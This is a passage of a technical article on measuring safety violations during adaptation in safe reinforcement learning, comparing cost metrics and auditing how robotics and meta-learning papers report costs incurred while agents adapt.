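Ni and Kamgarpour's January 2026 paper on constrained meta-learning drops the assumption that the agent knows the test task, but still requires every policy it runs on that task to be safe. The agent first samples many tasks in a simulator and keeps a smaller set, chosen so that nearly any new task will be close to one of them. It then learns a good policy for each task in the set, and one cautious policy that is safe on all of them by a margin.

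On the real task, the agent begins with the cautious policy and chooses the candidate with the highest predicted reward. At the start of each episode, it picks one of the two policies at random and follows it for the whole episode. The probability of picking the candidate starts at zero. The agent gradually raises this probability if the average reward and cost match the simulator's predictions. Otherwise, it discards the candidate and tries another.

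The proof shows that each mixture has an expected cost within the budget, but the candidate on its own may not. Suppose that the budget is 25, the cautious policy costs 5 and the candidate costs 105. If the agent picks the candidate 20% of the time, the expected cost is

> 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 105 = 25

The mixture meets the definition of safe exploration. In ten episodes, however, the agent would on average run the candidate twice and exceed the budget by 80 each time, for a total excess cost of 160, which is more than A's. The algorithm reduces this risk by choosing probabilities for the first mixtures that would keep them safe even if the candidate were as bad as possible. Still, an evaluator should log which policy ran in each episode, because the mixture's expected cost may be far from that of either policy.

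The guarantee holds with high probability for a task drawn from the training distribution. The probability of failure may be as high as 26δ plus another term, where δ is a parameter that the designer chooses. For a 95% guarantee, δ has to be below 0.002, and the algorithm then begins by sampling more than ten million simulated tasks. This may be practical in a fast simulator, but the simulated tasks also have to represent those the agent will face in deployment. The theorem does not cover a floor outside the training distribution, and Ni and Kamgarpour leave such shifts to future work.

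Halving the cautious policy's margin at least quadruples the bound on the real experience needed to find a near-optimal policy. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do much better on the hardest problems. Training in the simulator helps most when the tasks are similar, and helps little when they are spread evenly over many dimensions.

Ni and Kamgarpour tested the algorithm on a seven-by-seven grid, where the agent has to reach a goal while avoiding unsafe cells. Tasks differ in how often the agent moves in a random direction instead of the one it chose. The best route is a shortcut between the unsafe cells when random moves are rare, and a longer path around the edge when they are more frequent. They drew ten test tasks and compared their algorithm with three others, including Xu and Zhu's, all starting from the same cautious policy. They report that all four explored safely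 and that their algorithm had about half the reward regret of the best alternative.

The safety result limits only expected cost, so a policy can count as safe even if it sometimes enters unsafe cells. Entering an unsafe cell costs 10, the limit on expected cost is 1.5, and each step reduces the weight of later costs by 10%. An agent that enters an unsafe cell after five steps therefore incurs a discounted cost of about 5.9, nearly four times the limit. But a policy that did this once in every four episodes, and was otherwise safe, would have an expected cost just under 1.5 and would count as safe throughout the experiment.

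The published plot also averages the constraint values over the ten runs, each with its own task. The theorem doesn't allow low costs on some tasks to offset a violation on another, but an averaged plot could hide such a violation. A plot of the highest expected cost in any run, like Xu and Zhu's, would test the guarantee better, and the realised cost of each episode would show how much harm the agent did while exploring.

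Some newer work applies the safety requirement to the individual states an agent visits, rather than limiting the expected cost of an episode. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) aims for this statewise safety. It treats the agent's uncertainty about its task as part of the agent's situation, and checks whether the agent can remain safe from that situation. This is closer to what most people would mean by a safe robot, since an agent could no longer make up for a collision in one episode by avoiding collisions in others.

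## Weighing violations against task performance

Suppose we add a fourth method, D, to the friction example. When the floor changes, D switches off the robot's motors and leaves them off for all ten episodes. As long as nothing runs into the robot, D's total cost, excess cost, worst-episode cost and final cost are all zero. D therefore beats A, B and C on all four measures, although its robot does no work.

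Real agents can learn something close to this. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained agents to cross an island in a grid world without entering the water, which brought a penalty and ended the episode. After early penalties, a standard agent came to rate nearly every position as dangerous and moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the episode timed out. When the researchers added the distance to the nearest water to the agent's observations, it learned to reach the goal. The agent had been too cautious because it didn't know where the danger was, and an agent may also lack this knowledge just after a shift.

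Harder tasks make inactivity more likely. Girstl and colleagues report that TRPO-PID, a Lagrangian method, reached the goal within its cost budget about 6,000 times per training run in a one-room grid, but only 0.3 times per run with two rooms. In the two-room grid, its average cost at the end was zero, and its reward was −10, the lowest possible, because the agent wandered until time ran out in every episode. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that learn from images, includes versions of its tasks with severe consequences for violations, such as losing all collected weapons. In these versions, agents trained with two safe learning methods became so cautious that they earned almost no reward, except on one task where an agent trained with one of the methods learned to climb down a cave without falling.

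### Cost and success in robots that keep adapting

Coursey and colleagues measured cost and performance on three benchmarks with repeated changes. In two of them, a robot runs under a speed limit. One uses the two-legged runner that loses and regains a leg, and the other uses a four-legged robot that loses its front or back legs. In the third, Safe Continual World, a robot arm has to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer, spending two million steps on each task, and then repeat the sequence. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal, and the cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, which is 90 when the mug lies flat.

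They compared eight methods with five training runs each. For each task, they added up the logged costs, divided by the number of times the agent visited the task, and averaged over tasks. One method ran out of memory on the arm benchmark, which leaves seven:

| Method | Success rate | Total cost | Standard deviation of cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO | 0.89 | 112,210 | 245,724 |
| PPO+EWC | 0.88 | 130,253 | 207,225 |
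| CPO | 0.85 | 68,818 | 92,071 |
| CF-EWC | 0.79 | 126,259 | 251,985 |
| Safe EWC | 0.14 | 25,014 | 23,110 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.12 | 55,758 | 97,359 |
| CPPO-PID | 0.01 | 18,057 | 20,716 |

PPO is a standard algorithm that does not account for cost. CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID are safe learning methods, and CPPO-PID uses the improved Lagrangian update of Stooke and colleagues. EWC protects network parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. Coursey and colleagues propose two versions of it. Safe EWC also subtracts five times the cost from the reward, while CF-EWC gives less protection to parameters linked to costly behaviour.

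An evaluator who looked only at cost would choose CPPO-PID, which succeeds in about 1% of attempts. PPO succeeds in 89% but incurs six times the cost.

The standard deviation is larger than the mean for six of the seven methods, so small differences in the cost column mean little. Part of the spread comes from differences between tasks. PPO's cost was 289,831 on the faucet task, 42,504 on the drawer task and 4,296 on the button task. On the button task, PPO had the lowest average cost and succeeded every time, while PPO-Lag had the highest, 121,709, and succeeded 28% of the time. An arm that goes straight to the button may have fewer chances to hit the mug than one that never learns where to go.

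The cost function probably also adds to the spread. If the mug falls and lies flat for 400 steps, the cost is 36,000. If the arm stands it up again after ten steps, the cost is 900, although the coffee has spilled in both cases. The researchers set the budget to 25 because they reasoned that a tilt of 25 degrees should be fine. But their constraint applies to cost added up over time, and a single step with the mug lying flat adds 90, more than three times the budget. This may help explain why some of the safe methods hardly learned the tasks.

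On the two-legged runner, a method that replays old experience had a lower total cost than PPO-Lag (667 against 831) but earned only a third of the reward. When the runner's back leg was missing, the method's cost was 25, and the next lowest was 387. Coursey and colleagues attribute these low costs largely to slow learning, since a poor runner rarely reaches the speed limit. Safe EWC was a clearer success on the four-legged robot, where it earned about the same reward as CPPO-PID (2,690 against 2,689) at less than half the cost (312 against 801).

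The tables report reward over the last 20 episodes of each task but no final cost, so they don't show whether a method ended within its budget or how much of its cost came from the period just after a change. The cost plots help a little by showing that CPO's cost jumped when the arm switched from the faucet to the button, and again when it made the same switch later.

The totals also don't seem to count every unsafe step. PPO's final reward on the undamaged runner was 3,892, which over a standard episode of 1,000 steps requires an average speed of at least 3.9 metres per second. The limit is 3.2, so the runner must have broken it often. Yet if its total cost of 20,007 counted every unsafe step, there would be only 20 per episode. The totals are probably sums of periodic averages from the training log. This shouldn't affect comparisons between methods if they were all logged the same way,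 but the totals shouldn't be read as violation counts.

### Safety Gym's dominance rule

Ray and colleagues suggest ranking every agent whose final policy meets the budget above those whose final policy doesn't. Among agents that meet it after equal amounts of training, one dominates another if it has either a higher return or a lower cost rate, and is no worse on the other measure.

This rule is attractive because nobody has to decide how much reward an unsafe step is worth, but it often leaves the comparison undecided. In the friction example, A's cost rate is lower than B's by one unsafe step in 10,000. If B earned twice as much reward as A, neither would dominate.

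The rule also favors inactive agents. D meets the budget and has a cost rate of zero, so no agent that incurs any cost can dominate it. D even ranks above an agent that performs its task very well but has a final cost of 26. Something similar happened with Safety Gym's four-legged robot, Doggo. Relative to standard PPO, a Lagrangian version of PPO had the lowest cost rate, 22%, and a return of 0%. Another Lagrangian method had a return of 5%, but it didn't dominate the first because its cost rate was higher, at 28%.

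An evaluator can fix this by requiring a minimum level of performance, such as 80% of the return before the shift, which D would fail to meet. The minimum has to be achievable, though, and perhaps no safe policy can reach 80% on a slippery floor.

The rule's strict requirement applies only to the final policy, and violations during adaptation count only through the cost rate.

### Reward lost during adaptation

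Another option is a practical counterpart to the theorists' regret, calculated from the returns in the log:

> reward lost = Σ (reference return − return in episode k)

If the reference return is 20 per episode and A earns 10, 14, 17 and 19 in its first four episodes and 20 in each episode after that, A loses 20 in total. D earns nothing and loses 200. A's total cost is 255 and D's is 0. Reporting reward lost next to total cost makes D's inactivity obvious.

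The measured loss of reward depends on the reference return. The undamaged runner's reward is roughly its speed added up over the episode, so a runner that never broke the speed limit could earn at most about 3,200. PPO earned 3,892 by breaking it. If an evaluator used PPO as the reference, every safe method would appear to lose reward just by obeying the limit. A better reference is the best return that any agent achieved within the budget after the shift. Even then, an agent can reduce its lost reward by taking unsafe shortcuts, so lost reward can't replace cost as a measure.

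Coursey and colleagues measure a related quantity, forgetting, which is the drop in performance between the end of one visit to a task and the start of the next. They divide this drop by how much performance improved during learning. CPPO-PID had the best score on the arm benchmark, −0.618, because it had learned almost nothing. Its success rates changed by about 0.01 or less between visits, but dividing those changes by a tiny improvement made the score look impressive.

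### Successes per violation

Some researchers combine success and safety in one ratio. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) tested a method in which one policy pursues the task and another takes over when a violation seems likely. They divided the number of successes so far by the number of violations so far, adding 1 to both to avoid dividing by zero. By this measure, their method was 2 to 20 times as efficient as the next best in simulation, and about three times as efficient on a surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching obstacles.

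The ratio is easy to understand when both counts are large, but it behaves oddly near zero violations:

| Successes | Violations | Ratio after adding 1 to both |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 101 |
| 100 | 1 | 50.5 |
| 100 | 2 | 33.7 |
| 100 | 150 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 199 | 5.0 |

When performance is scored as the ratio of successes to violations, with one added to each count, an agent's first violation halves its score, while its 151st barely changes it. This is why Thananjeyan and colleagues' plots have a sawtooth shape. The ratio also hides scale. An agent with 10 successes and 1 violation scores slightly higher than one with 1,000 successes and 199 violations, although the difference between them would matter to most people choosing an agent. An inactive agent scores 1, which is higher than the score of an agent that violates its constraint more often than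 it succeeds.

Adding 1 to both counts before dividing successes by violations can decide the ranking. An agent with 100 successes and no violations narrowly beats one with 400 successes and 3 violations, by 101 to 100.25. If the evaluator adds 2 instead, the first agent loses by 51 to 80.4. Averaging the ratio over runs makes the problem worse. If a method has 100 successes in each of two runs, with no violations in one and 49 in the other, its average ratio is 51.5. Adding up the counts before dividing gives about 4.

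The ratio counts every violation equally, however severe it is. In *Recovery RL*, a violation ends the episode, so each episode has at most one, but a cost that accumulates needs a different denominator. Dividing success by total cost on Coursey and colleagues' arm benchmark would put CPO first and CPPO-PID last. Safe EWC would come fifth, behind even PPO, although the researchers consider it the best compromise on that benchmark. The right ranking depends on how bad a spilled mug is compared with a failed task, and using the ratio means accepting an unstated answer to that question.

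Thananjeyan and colleagues also plot successes and violations separately, which avoids most of these problems. Evaluators who use the ratio should do the same.

### The safe goal count

Girstl and colleagues count the goals reached within a budget, which was 5 in their experiments. This measure avoids the problems of a ratio and is probably the best single number for a task with a clear goal, but it leaves out all the harm in the episodes it doesn't count.

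In the one-room grid, their agent SafeDQN reached the goal safely an average of 8,139 times per run, compared with 6,035 for TRPO-PID. However, 7,794 of SafeDQN's 15,933 trips to the goal went over the budget, compared with 833 for TRPO-PID. SafeDQN reached the goal more often in the same 500,000 steps, which gave it more chances both to succeed safely and to exceed the budget.

Trips that never reach the goal don't appear in either count. In the two-room grid, TRPO-PID and another method, PCPO, both had almost no safe successes, but TRPO-PID's final cost was zero while PCPO's was 364 per episode. The safe goal count can't distinguish an agent that does nothing from one that spends hundreds of steps in forbidden cells, so it should be reported with total cost.

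It may be better to report violations and task performance separately than to combine them into one score. Mani and colleagues train each method with several safety settings and plot the final return against the total cost during learning. An overcautious setting appears as a point with low cost and low return, and readers can choose the compromise that suits them. In an adaptation study, the average return over the whole adaptation period would be a better vertical axis, since final return leaves out the work the robot failed to do while adapting.

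### When early violations are worth accepting

One objection to counting early violations so carefully is that they may be justified, since an agent that takes risks may adapt sooner and be more useful afterwards. Mani and colleagues' experiments give this some support. When they put more emphasis on safety, violations during learning fell for every agent, but so did final performance.

Whether better performance justifies extra violations during adaptation depends on how bad an unsafe step is and how long the benefits last. Suppose a bold method takes 80 more unsafe steps than a cautious one while adapting. Afterwards, the two are equally safe, but the bold method earns 2 more reward per episode. If the designer would give up 0.5 reward to avoid one unsafe step, the extra violations are equivalent to losing 40 reward, which the bold method recovers in 20 episodes. If the designer would give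 up 10 reward, recovery takes 400 episodes. A robot that has to adapt to a new floor every ten episodes should use the cautious method in both cases.

When the bold method also ends up with a lower cost, as A does compared with C, its later safety gains can outweigh its early violations after the break-even horizon, even without counting task performance.

The objection is therefore strongest when harm is small and repairable and conditions stay stable for a long time. Time spent on repairs should also count as part of adaptation. Thananjeyan and colleagues give the example of a robot that knocks over a milk carton while learning to take it out of a fridge. Someone has to wipe up the milk and replace the carton before the robot can continue. If this takes half an hour each time, the bold method may not adapt faster.

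The calculation changes if a violation can end the deployment. Suppose each unsafe step has a 1% chance of wrecking the robot. A takes 185 unsafe steps in its first three episodes, so its chance of surviving them is about 16%. C takes 36 and has a 70% chance.

No amount of extra reward compensates an injured person, but A would injure fewer people than C in a long enough deployment if each unsafe step carried the same small risk of injury, because A eventually takes fewer unsafe steps. This assumes that the deployment continues after someone gets hurt. In practice, the operator would probably stop the robot, so the later reduction in injuries would not happen. The comparison also assumes that A and C are the only options, when the designer could first let the agent practise in a simulator, or behind a shield with interventions counted separately.

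*SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that the budget should be zero when unsafe states represent accidents or damage to an expensive robot, because a positive budget introduces an arbitrary level of acceptable risk and confuses what the designer wants with a setting that makes training easier. This seems right as a goal, but the *HASARD* results show that agents may learn nothing useful under such strict conditions. *HASARD* suggests starting with a larger budget and gradually reducing it to zero. That is sensible in a simulator, but on a real machine it would mean accepting the accidents that the zero budget was supposed to prevent.

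An evaluator should separate harms that can be undone from those that can't. The distinction should apply to harms rather than actions because, as Ray and colleagues point out, a ban on irreversible actions would also rule out good ones, such as gluing two parts together correctly. A scrape on a padded barrier can go into a total that later performance may outweigh. Collisions with people should be counted separately, with a limit of zero, and a method that exceeds the limit should fail regardless of its reward.

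## Auditing what published adaptation studies report

Researchers who train agents from scratch in a simulator usually report final cost. It would be easy to assume that researchers who study adaptation do the same and leave out the violations along the way. An abstract rarely settles the matter, since the same paper may have a cost curve for one experiment and only a final figure for the next. An evaluator can check by asking four questions about each experiment:

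- Which episodes did the researchers measure?
- Was the agent still adapting during those episodes?
- Did they add up the costs, average them or take the maximum?
- What could have happened in the period they left out?

The table below gives the answers for seven papers. Two are familiar, *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* and the adaptive shielding study by Kwon and colleagues. *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Josifovski, Gu and colleagues, 2025) moved policies from a simulator to a real robot arm and let them keep learning there. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) trained agents on new tasks while preserving their safe behavior on old ones. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) added a shield to simulated cars in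 changing traffic.

The other two papers are older, and both use meta-learning. In *MESA*, Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) trained agents to recognise danger quickly in a new environment and compared them with CARL, a cautious adaptation method from 2020. In *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming*, Cho and Sun (2023) looked for a starting policy that a few constrained updates could adapt to a new task.

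| Study | Episodes measured | Still adapting? | How costs are combined | What the results could leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* | Every test episode | Yes | Average for each episode, and worst episode | Which runs went over their own budgets early on |
| Josifovski and colleagues, reaching | All learning episodes | Yes | Average per step | The number of emergency stops |
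| Josifovski and colleagues, grasping | Tests after adaptation | No | Average per step | Collisions in 100 learning episodes |
| Kwon and colleagues | 100 test episodes | Yes, within each episode | Average per step | Whether violations come early in an episode |
| Anisimov and colleagues | Tests after adaptation | No | Share of safe states and episodes, old task only | All violations while learning the new task |
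| Luo and colleagues, including CARL | All online learning | Yes | Running total | Violations in data collected beforehand |
| Cho and Sun | Every round of adaptation | Yes | Average for each round | Single bad episodes |
| Tomashevskiy | Tests in four kinds of traffic | Only the shield | Average collision rate | When the collisions happened |

The assumption is mostly wrong for this sample. Only Anisimov and colleagues leave out violations during adaptation altogether, and Josifovski and colleagues leave them out for one of two tasks. The published costs in the other five papers, and the totals that Coursey and colleagues report for their damaged runner and robot arm, come at least partly from episodes in which something was still adapting. The practice goes back to at least 2021, when Luo and colleagues plotted violations during adaptation.

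Only Luo and colleagues plot a running total, and only *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* reports worst-episode cost. The other papers rely on averages, which often can't show how bad a single run was or when the violations happened.

These seven papers may make the field look better than it is, because they are not a systematic survey. All seven are about safety under changing conditions, so the researchers had an obvious reason to look at violations during adaptation. Those who care mainly about how fast an agent regains its performance may not do so. To find out how common the practice is, someone would have to choose a set of conferences and years and check every adaptation paper in it against the same questions.

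### Cost in every test episode

*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* has the most complete reporting in the sample. It requires the expected cost to stay within the budget in every test episode, including the first. One plot shows the average cost of each episode in order, and another shows the worst-episode cost for each budget.

Their simplest task, SafeDarkRoom, uses a nine-by-nine grid with a hidden goal and, in their example, 25 hidden obstacles. The agent can sense only its own position. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and a cost of 1 each time it steps on an obstacle. SafeDarkMujoco is a similar task for a simulated point robot or car that moves continuously. SafeVelocity, a third group of tasks, gives simulated runners target speeds that did not occur in training.

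The settings allow 50 episodes of up to 30 steps on the grid and 20 episodes of up to 75 steps in the other tasks. A run therefore lasts at most 1,500 steps, and the agent can keep every step in its record.

To make the test hard, the researchers place obstacles and goals mostly near the centre, where the agent starts, during training and mostly near the edges in the tests. By their formula, the centre cell is about 17 times as likely as a corner to be picked for an obstacle in training, and the odds reverse in the tests. This changes the layout rather than the dynamics, but the agent still has to adapt to an unfamiliar place.

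The study's method, SCARED, trains a Transformer on many tasks and penalises cost only in episodes that go over the budget. The study compares it with three other methods. Safe algorithm distillation trains a Transformer to imitate the learning histories of a Lagrangian method. The other two, MAML with a penalty and Xu and Zhu's SafeMeta, update their parameters during the test. MAML learns a starting policy designed for fast updates.

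SCARED's cost fell and its return rose over successive episodes in every environment. Safe algorithm distillation did fairly well on the grid, but in SafeDarkMujoco its return improved without any drop in cost, and with a four-legged runner its cost rose and its return fell.

SafeMeta earned higher returns on the speed tasks but did not reduce its violations, even though it kept updating its parameters. The researchers take this as a sign that parameter updates can't control cost unless the agent also remembers earlier episodes. This is plausible for hidden obstacles, because an agent that remembers where it hit one can avoid that cell next time, whereas a few updates may not store the location. But SCARED and SafeMeta also differ in their networks and training methods, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of memory. A version of SafeMeta with access to earlier episodes would be a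 better test. The result doesn't contradict SafeMeta's theoretical guarantee, which assumes the agent knows the task.

The height of SafeMeta's cost curve matters more than its slope for judging safety, because a method that starts within its budget does not need to reduce its cost. But the height is difficult to compare with a budget, because the researchers drew 100 budgets between 1 and 10 for the grid and averaged the results. Suppose one run has a budget of 1, another has a budget of 10, and both have a cost of 5 in the first episode. Their average cost of 5 is below their average budget of 5.5, but the first run's cost is five times its budget.

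SCARED also had a slightly higher average budget than safe algorithm distillation, whose targets started at zero. The averages were about 5.5 and 5 on the grid, and about 30 and 25 in SafeDarkMujoco. SCARED's lower costs are therefore slightly more impressive, because they were achieved under a budget that allowed more.

The plot of worst-episode cost avoids the problem by showing each budget separately. SCARED's worst-episode cost follows the budget closely, and the researchers report that nearly all episodes respected it. This is stronger evidence than a falling average, because a run whose worst episode is within the budget has zero excess cost. The worst episode also limits the total cost, since 50 episodes that each cost at most 5 can't add up to more than 250.

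There are three reasons for some caution. First, the plotted values are averages over test tasks, so when the average worst-episode cost equals the budget, some runs may have gone over while others stayed under. Second, SCARED had an advantage on this measure because its penalty during training rises or falls according to the worst episode in each run. Third, the larger budgets are generous. Obstacles cover 25 of the 81 cells, so an agent that spread its time evenly over the grid would step on obstacles about nine times in 30 steps, and a budget of 10 would hardly restrict it.

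### Violations outside the measured episodes

Josifovski and colleagues trained policies in a simulator with noisy sensors and widely varying joint properties, then adapted them on a KUKA industrial arm. They are the only researchers in the sample to show costs from a physical robot while it was learning, though for only one of their two tasks.

In that task, the arm moves two joints to reach four targets in sequence. An episode lasts up to ten seconds and ends early if a joint reaches its safety limit. The cost of such a stop is the distance from the target multiplied by the number of steps remaining. The researchers gave each policy ten updates per target and ten episodes per update, or 400 episodes per run, and plotted the average cost per step throughout. They tested adaptation with and without a cost constraint, and with and without EWC, which here protects the parameters that mattered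 most in the simulator.

Without the constraint, the arm learned to move faster, overshot the targets and hit its joint limits, and it never recovered. With the constraint, the average cost stayed within the limit from the simulator and moved towards a new limit one tenth as high. The plots also show that the full method, which combines the constraint with EWC, took longer to become safe when the starting policy was poor, because EWC slowed changes to the policy. In separate tests after each target, the full method was the only one that improved on the original policy across all four targets.

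For the second task, grasping a small box on a stand, the researchers report only tests after adaptation. On the real arm, the success rate rose from 20% to 60%, and the average cost per step fell from 0.1 to zero.

These numbers give a rough idea of what may have happened in between. Each collision adds 100 to the cost and a full episode has 400 steps, so an average cost of 0.1 per step corresponds to two collisions in five full-length episodes. This would fit one test episode for each of the five training runs. If the original policy collided equally often while learning, the arm would have had about four collisions in the first ten episodes, before the first policy update. Adaptation then continued for another 90 episodes, and the final cost of zero doesn't show whether the arm had five more collisions or fifty.

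Anisimov and colleagues leave out violations on the new task because their method protects the old one. An agent first learns a safe policy for a small grid. The method then calculates a range for each network parameter. As long as all parameters stay within their ranges, the agent's preferred action is safe in every dangerous position on that grid. While the agent learns a second grid, the method moves any parameter that leaves its range back to the nearest permitted value, so the guarantee for the first grid holds after every update.

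In the Frozen Lake task, the agent has to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. After ordinary retraining on a new layout, the average share of safe episodes on the old layout was 10%, compared with 60% for EWC and 100% for SafeAdapt. Agents trained with each of the three methods reached the goal every time on the new layout.

However, the agent learned the new layout by trial and error, and the guarantee doesn't cover that layout's holes, which are in different places. The published results for the new layout include only reward and success. Even a reward curve would not show the falls, because an agent that falls into a hole and one that wanders until time runs out both earn zero. Safety on the old task is valuable if the old conditions may return, as they do for Coursey and colleagues' runner, but violations during adaptation occur on the new task.

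Luo and colleagues count every violation during online learning, but their method, MESA, uses data from the new environment before online learning begins. MESA first trains a safety critic, a network that predicts the risk of a future violation, on records from several environments. It then adjusts the critic with a small dataset from the new environment. The agent starts learning its task there only after this adjustment, with a recovery policy like the one in *Recovery RL*. The plots of cumulative violations begin at this last stage.

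The small datasets contain a lot of unsafe behaviour, because they come from random actions:

| New environment | Steps in the dataset | Unsafe steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| Navigation 1 | about 100 | 15 |
| Navigation 2 | about 200 | 36 |
| Balancing a longer pole | 1,000 | 200 |
| Two-legged runner with a disabled joint | 40,000 | 2,400 |
| Four-legged robot with a disabled joint | 40,000 | 11,200 |

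Luo and colleagues report these numbers, but a reader can't add them directly to the curves because episodes in the dataset continue after a violation. One fall can therefore produce many unsafe steps there, while in online learning the first violation ends the episode.

Whether violations in the dataset should count depends on where the data comes from. Luo and colleagues have in mind accident logs from earlier deployments, where the harm has already happened. But if a joint has only just failed, there may be no logs, and someone would have to let the damaged robot move at random for 40 episodes to collect the data. In a test with the two-legged runner, a quarter of the data worked nearly as well, so fewer episodes could be enough. Two of the comparison methods used the same dataset, so MESA's advantage over them is fair. The unconstrained agent needed no such data, so its curve includes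 all of its violations, while MESA's curve omits those that occurred during data collection.

CARL learns a model of the dynamics in several source environments and uses the model's uncertainty to avoid risky actions in a new environment. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, it was among the best methods in the first navigation task but made little progress in the second. With both damaged robots, it mostly satisfied the constraint but hardly learned to run, as the plots of return show.

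### Adaptation within a single episode

Kwon and colleagues change gravity, friction and three other properties from one episode to the next, so their agent has to adapt again in each of the 100 test episodes. Their cost rate therefore includes violations during adaptation, but mixes them with everything that happens later in the episode.

This matters because their shield does not apply its safety margin in the first 100 steps of each episode, while it collects the prediction errors that set the margin. Suppose an agent is unsafe on ten of those steps and on none of the next 900. Its cost rate is 1%, the same as an agent with one unsafe step in every hundred. If the dynamics changed every 100 steps instead of every 1,000, the first agent's cost rate would be 10% and the second's would still be 1%. Reporting a separate cost rate for the first 100 steps would distinguish the two agents and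 take almost no extra work.

The tests were demanding in other respects. The researchers used more obstacles than in training and more extreme values of the hidden properties. They also gave those values to the competing methods, which therefore didn't have to infer them, but the full method still balanced return and cost better. The training results come closer to measuring final cost, because the plot uses only the last 20 epochs.

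The paper also reports a shielding rate of 7% to 29% of steps, depending on the robot and task. This is the share of steps on which a quick check failed and the shield examined several candidate actions. It isn't an intervention count, because the shield didn't necessarily prevent something unsafe on each of those steps.

In Tomashevskiy's driving experiments, the policy stays fixed and only the shield adapts. The shield divides the remaining cost budget by the number of remaining steps to get the highest cost it will allow on the next step. It lowers this limit when traffic is dense or changes suddenly. Averaged over four driving tasks and four levels of changing traffic, the collision rate fell from 0.0822 without the shield to 0.0069 with it.

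Tomashevskiy also plots the rates for each level of change, so a reader could spot a kind of traffic in which the shield failed. The paper argues for a shield because a cumulative budget can hide short bursts of unsafe behaviour. A collision rate can hide them too, because it doesn't show whether the remaining collisions cluster just after the traffic changes, when the shield has had the least time to respond.

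### Recovering totals from a published cost curve

When a paper plots cost by episode but gives no total, a reader can estimate it from the area under the curve. This involves reading off several points, joining them with straight lines and adding up the area below:

> total cost ≈ Σ (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ) × (yᵢ + yᵢ₊₁) / 2 + (first y + last y) / 2

Here x is the episode number and y is the cost at each point. Each episode is one unit wide, so lines drawn from episode 1 to episode 10 cover only half of each of those two episodes. The last term corrects for the missing halves.

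The friction example shows how accurate this is:

| Episodes read from the curve | Estimate for A | Estimate for C |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1, 5, 10 | 294 | 120 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 | 261.5 | 120 |
| All ten | 255 | 178 |

The estimate of A's total from three points is 15% too high, because A's cost falls steeply at first and the straight line between points runs above it. Adding two points near the start reduces the error to under 3%. For C, both sets of points miss the episode with a cost of 70, so a reader should look for spikes before choosing the points.

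The reader may need to convert the horizontal axis to episodes. If it counts environment steps, they have to divide the area under the curve by the length of an episode. If it counts updates, they need to know how many episodes the agent ran between updates. Cho and Sun, for instance, plot cost against training iterations. In one of their tasks, agents practise driving in a circle among three to seven hazards, then adapt to larger circles with seven to twelve hazards and a cost limit of 5 instead of 10. Their method stayed below the new limit, while the others were unstable or failed. But an average cost of 4 per episode over 20 iterations could mean a total of 800 with ten episodes per iteration, or 4,000 with fifty.

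The quantity on the vertical axis can also make violations hard to count. In Josifovski and colleagues' reaching task, a stop at a distance of 0.1 with 80 steps remaining receives a penalty of 8, and so does a stop at a distance of 0.4 with 20 steps remaining. Even a perfect reading of the curve would not show how many times the arm had to stop. Luo and colleagues' plots are much easier to use because they show cumulative violations. The height of the curve is the total so far, and the difference between two heights is the number of violations in between.

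Many researchers smooth their curves by averaging each value with its neighbours. This leaves the total almost unchanged, except near the ends of the run, but distorts the other measures. If C's curve shows three-episode averages, its single spike of 70 becomes three values of 31.3. The total is still 178, but the apparent excess cost drops from 45 to 19, the worst episode looks less than half as bad, and the number of episodes over the budget rises from one to three.

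At the start of a run, smoothing can distort the total as well. Software handles the first few values in different ways, because they have too few neighbours. With A's costs and averages of three episodes, the area depends on the method:

| Treatment of the first episodes | Apparent total cost of A |
|---|---:|
| Average each episode with up to two earlier ones | 332 |
| Average each episode with the one before and the one after | 250 |
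| Start the curve once three episodes are available | 167 |

The true total is 255. A reader who doesn't know how the researchers smoothed the curve should treat its left edge with suspicion.

**Averaging over seeds.** The area under an averaged cost curve is a good estimate of the average total cost, because summing and averaging can be done in either order. Excess cost and worst-episode cost have to be calculated within each run before averaging, so an averaged curve gives only lower bounds on their averages.

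The spread of rewards across agents can also help identify violations. In Anisimov and colleagues' other task, Poisoned Apple, the agent earns 1 for each safe apple and loses 1 for each poisoned one. On the new layout, the ten agents trained with EWC had an average reward of 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.30, while every agent trained with the other two adaptation methods earned 0.96. Nine agents with 0.96 and one with −0.04 would give the EWC figures. Since all ten completed the task, the tenth agent probably collected an extra poisoned apple. The paper has no safety figures for this layout, so the reward is the only sign of that violation.

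This works only because the possible rewards are so limited. Cho and Sun ran three seeds and plotted the mean and standard error. A reader can't recover three costs from those two numbers, and so can't tell whether one run went far over the limit.

If a paper gives the total cost and worst-episode cost of an individual run, a reader can at least put limits on its excess cost. When the worst episode is over the budget d,

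> worst − d ≤ excess cost ≤ total × (worst − d) / worst

The lower limit assumes that no other episode went over. The upper limit assumes that all the cost came from episodes as bad as the worst one. For C, the range is 45 to 114, and the true value is 45. For A, the range is 65 to 184, and the true value is 110. These ranges are wide, but they would still rule out an excess as small as B's 11.

**Separate test episodes.** Readers usually can't work out the violations during learning from separate tests, even if the researchers plot the test results as a curve. In-context agents are an exception if the test is itself the adaptation run, as it is for SCARED. When researchers test an agent only after it has adapted, as in the grasping experiment, there is no curve at all. A reader who wants to know how often the arm hit the stand would have to ask the researchers for their training logs.

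## Testing whether the choice of metric changes the ranking

In the friction example, the choice of metric changes the ranking a great deal:

| Measure | Safest | Second | Least safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final cost | A | C | B |
| Total cost over 5 episodes | C | B | A |
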